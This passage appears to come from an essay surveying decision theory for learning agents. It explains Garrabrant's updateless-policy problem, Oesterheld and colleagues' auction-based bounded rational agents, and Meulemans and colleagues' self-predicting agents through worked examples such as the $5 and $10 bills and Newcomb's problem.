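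Garrabrant's other obstacle arises when an agent should choose its policy before it learns something. Suppose an agent sees a coin land and then chooses between $5 and $10. A very powerful predictor doesn't see the coin. On heads, the agent gets an extra $100 if the predictor expects it to take the $5 on tails. An agent that takes the $10 on heads and the $5 on tails gets $110 on heads and $5 on tails, an average of $57.50, while an agent that always takes the $10 gets $10.

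A learner will end up always taking the $10. When the coin lands heads, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done on tails. When the coin lands tails, there is no reward for the prediction, and the $10 is worth more. So after either result, the agent is right to believe taking the $10 is best, and exploring will only confirm it. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret, where you may want to behave the same way whether or not you have one, even though it leaves you worse off when you don't have one.

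Under updateless decision theory, the agent would ignore the coin and choose the policy that looked best beforehand. Garrabrant doesn't know how to do this with a logical inductor, because the inductor's beliefs about mathematics don't come from a fixed prior that the agent could return to.

### Promises that the agent has to test

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines rewards only for the options an agent takes, so the theory has no facts about what rewards the other options would have given. It judges the agent by whether the agent's estimates survive testing.

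In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its own reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and attaches a number to it, which they call a promise. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

- **No overestimation:** in the long run, its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

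Suppose an agent takes the $5 bill in every round and estimates $5. One hypothesis recommends the $10 bill and promises $10. The agent has to test it, and every test yields exactly $10, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and must raise its estimate to at least $10 in all but finitely many rounds. The condition on overestimation then requires the agent to earn $10 on average, so it must take the $10 bill in almost every round.

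Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that holds an auction among its hypotheses in each round. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays what it promised and receives the reward. A hypothesis that recommends the $5 bill and promises $12 therefore loses $7 every time it wins. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so one with a poor record eventually gets another test. The allowances become so small that their effect on the agent's average estimate disappears.

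The dominant trader in Garrabrant's market could keep its money because the market called off its bets. In the auction, a hypothesis affects the agent's choice only if it wins, and the agent then takes the option it recommends and tests whether that option yields what the hypothesis promised. To keep the agent from taking the $10 bill, a hypothesis must recommend another option and promise more for it, because it cannot bid on the claim that the bill is worthless.

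The theory also covers a problem in which an agent that knows everything can't choose consistently. A safe option gives a reward of 0.5. A risky option gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows it will choose the safe option also knows that the risky one would give 1, so it prefers the risky one, but choosing that would give it 0. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the safe option in almost every round. The hypothesis that it should take the risky option and will get 1 fails every test, and the agent doesn't need a view about what the risky option would have given in the rounds when it took the safe one.

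Such an agent also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, whereas the learners in Bell and colleagues' version take both. Much of the difference comes from how the predictor works. Oesterheld and colleagues' result assumes that the agent gets the million whenever it takes one box, even when it is only testing. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor responds to the learner's overall probabilities, so a learner that rarely takes one box usually finds the opaque box empty when it does.

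The guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't help an agent facing its first choice. The theory also often doesn't determine what two such agents will do when they meet. They may learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or they may settle on other patterns of play, as long as each gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself.

### Learning to predict one's own actions

Oesterheld and colleagues' agents don't need to predict their own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do predict them. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent updates the probabilities of these universes on its own actions and observations. Its predictions about itself become accurate in the long run if the true universe is among its hypotheses, which is a demanding condition.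 Wyeth and Hutter (2025) described a similar agent whose own behaviour lies outside its hypotheses, and which fails to learn from some sequences of actions and observations.

When the agent computes its best policy, it considers only what it would expect to observe after each action. It ignores its forecast of what it will do, so an accurate forecast doesn't give it a reason to act as predicted. A less demanding version of the agent looks one step ahead and uses its forecast of its later actions to judge what will happen after that step. Levi could accept this version, since he allowed people to predict their later choices.

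Because the agent treats its action as evidence about its universe, it may also treat the action as evidence about other agents. Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical and care only about the current round. Each starts with some probability that the other is a copy. They defect at first, but their moves always match, so each comes to think it more likely that the other is a copy. Let *q* be the probability they give to a policy that always defects against a defector. If their initial probability of facing a copy is above *q* / (1 + *q*), they eventually switch to cooperating for good, and if it is below, they defect forever. With *q* at 5%, the threshold is about 4.8%.

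To calculate conditional values, the agent must give every action a nonzero probability. Meulemans and colleagues call this a grain of uncertainty, and note that including one universe where everything happens at random is enough to provide it. This requirement constrains the agent's beliefs but doesn't make it try any action.

The example of the two bills shows how little it may help. Suppose the agent has to learn what the bills pay and considers only two universes. It is 99.9% sure that it is in a universe where it always takes the $5 and each bill pays its face value. It assigns the remaining 0.1% to a universe where it picks a bill at random and gets $0, $1, $5 or $10 with equal probability. If it supposes that it takes the $10, it rules out the first universe, because it never takes the $10 there. Only the random universe is left, so it values the $10 bill at $4. It takes the $5, as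 it predicted, and becomes surer of the first universe.

When an action's probability reaches zero, Meulemans and colleagues take its value from a series of models that give the action smaller and smaller probabilities. The value depends on which series one chooses. If each model in the series mixes in a little of the random universe, taking the $10 bill is still valued at $4, and an agent that never takes the bill will never see evidence that this value is wrong.
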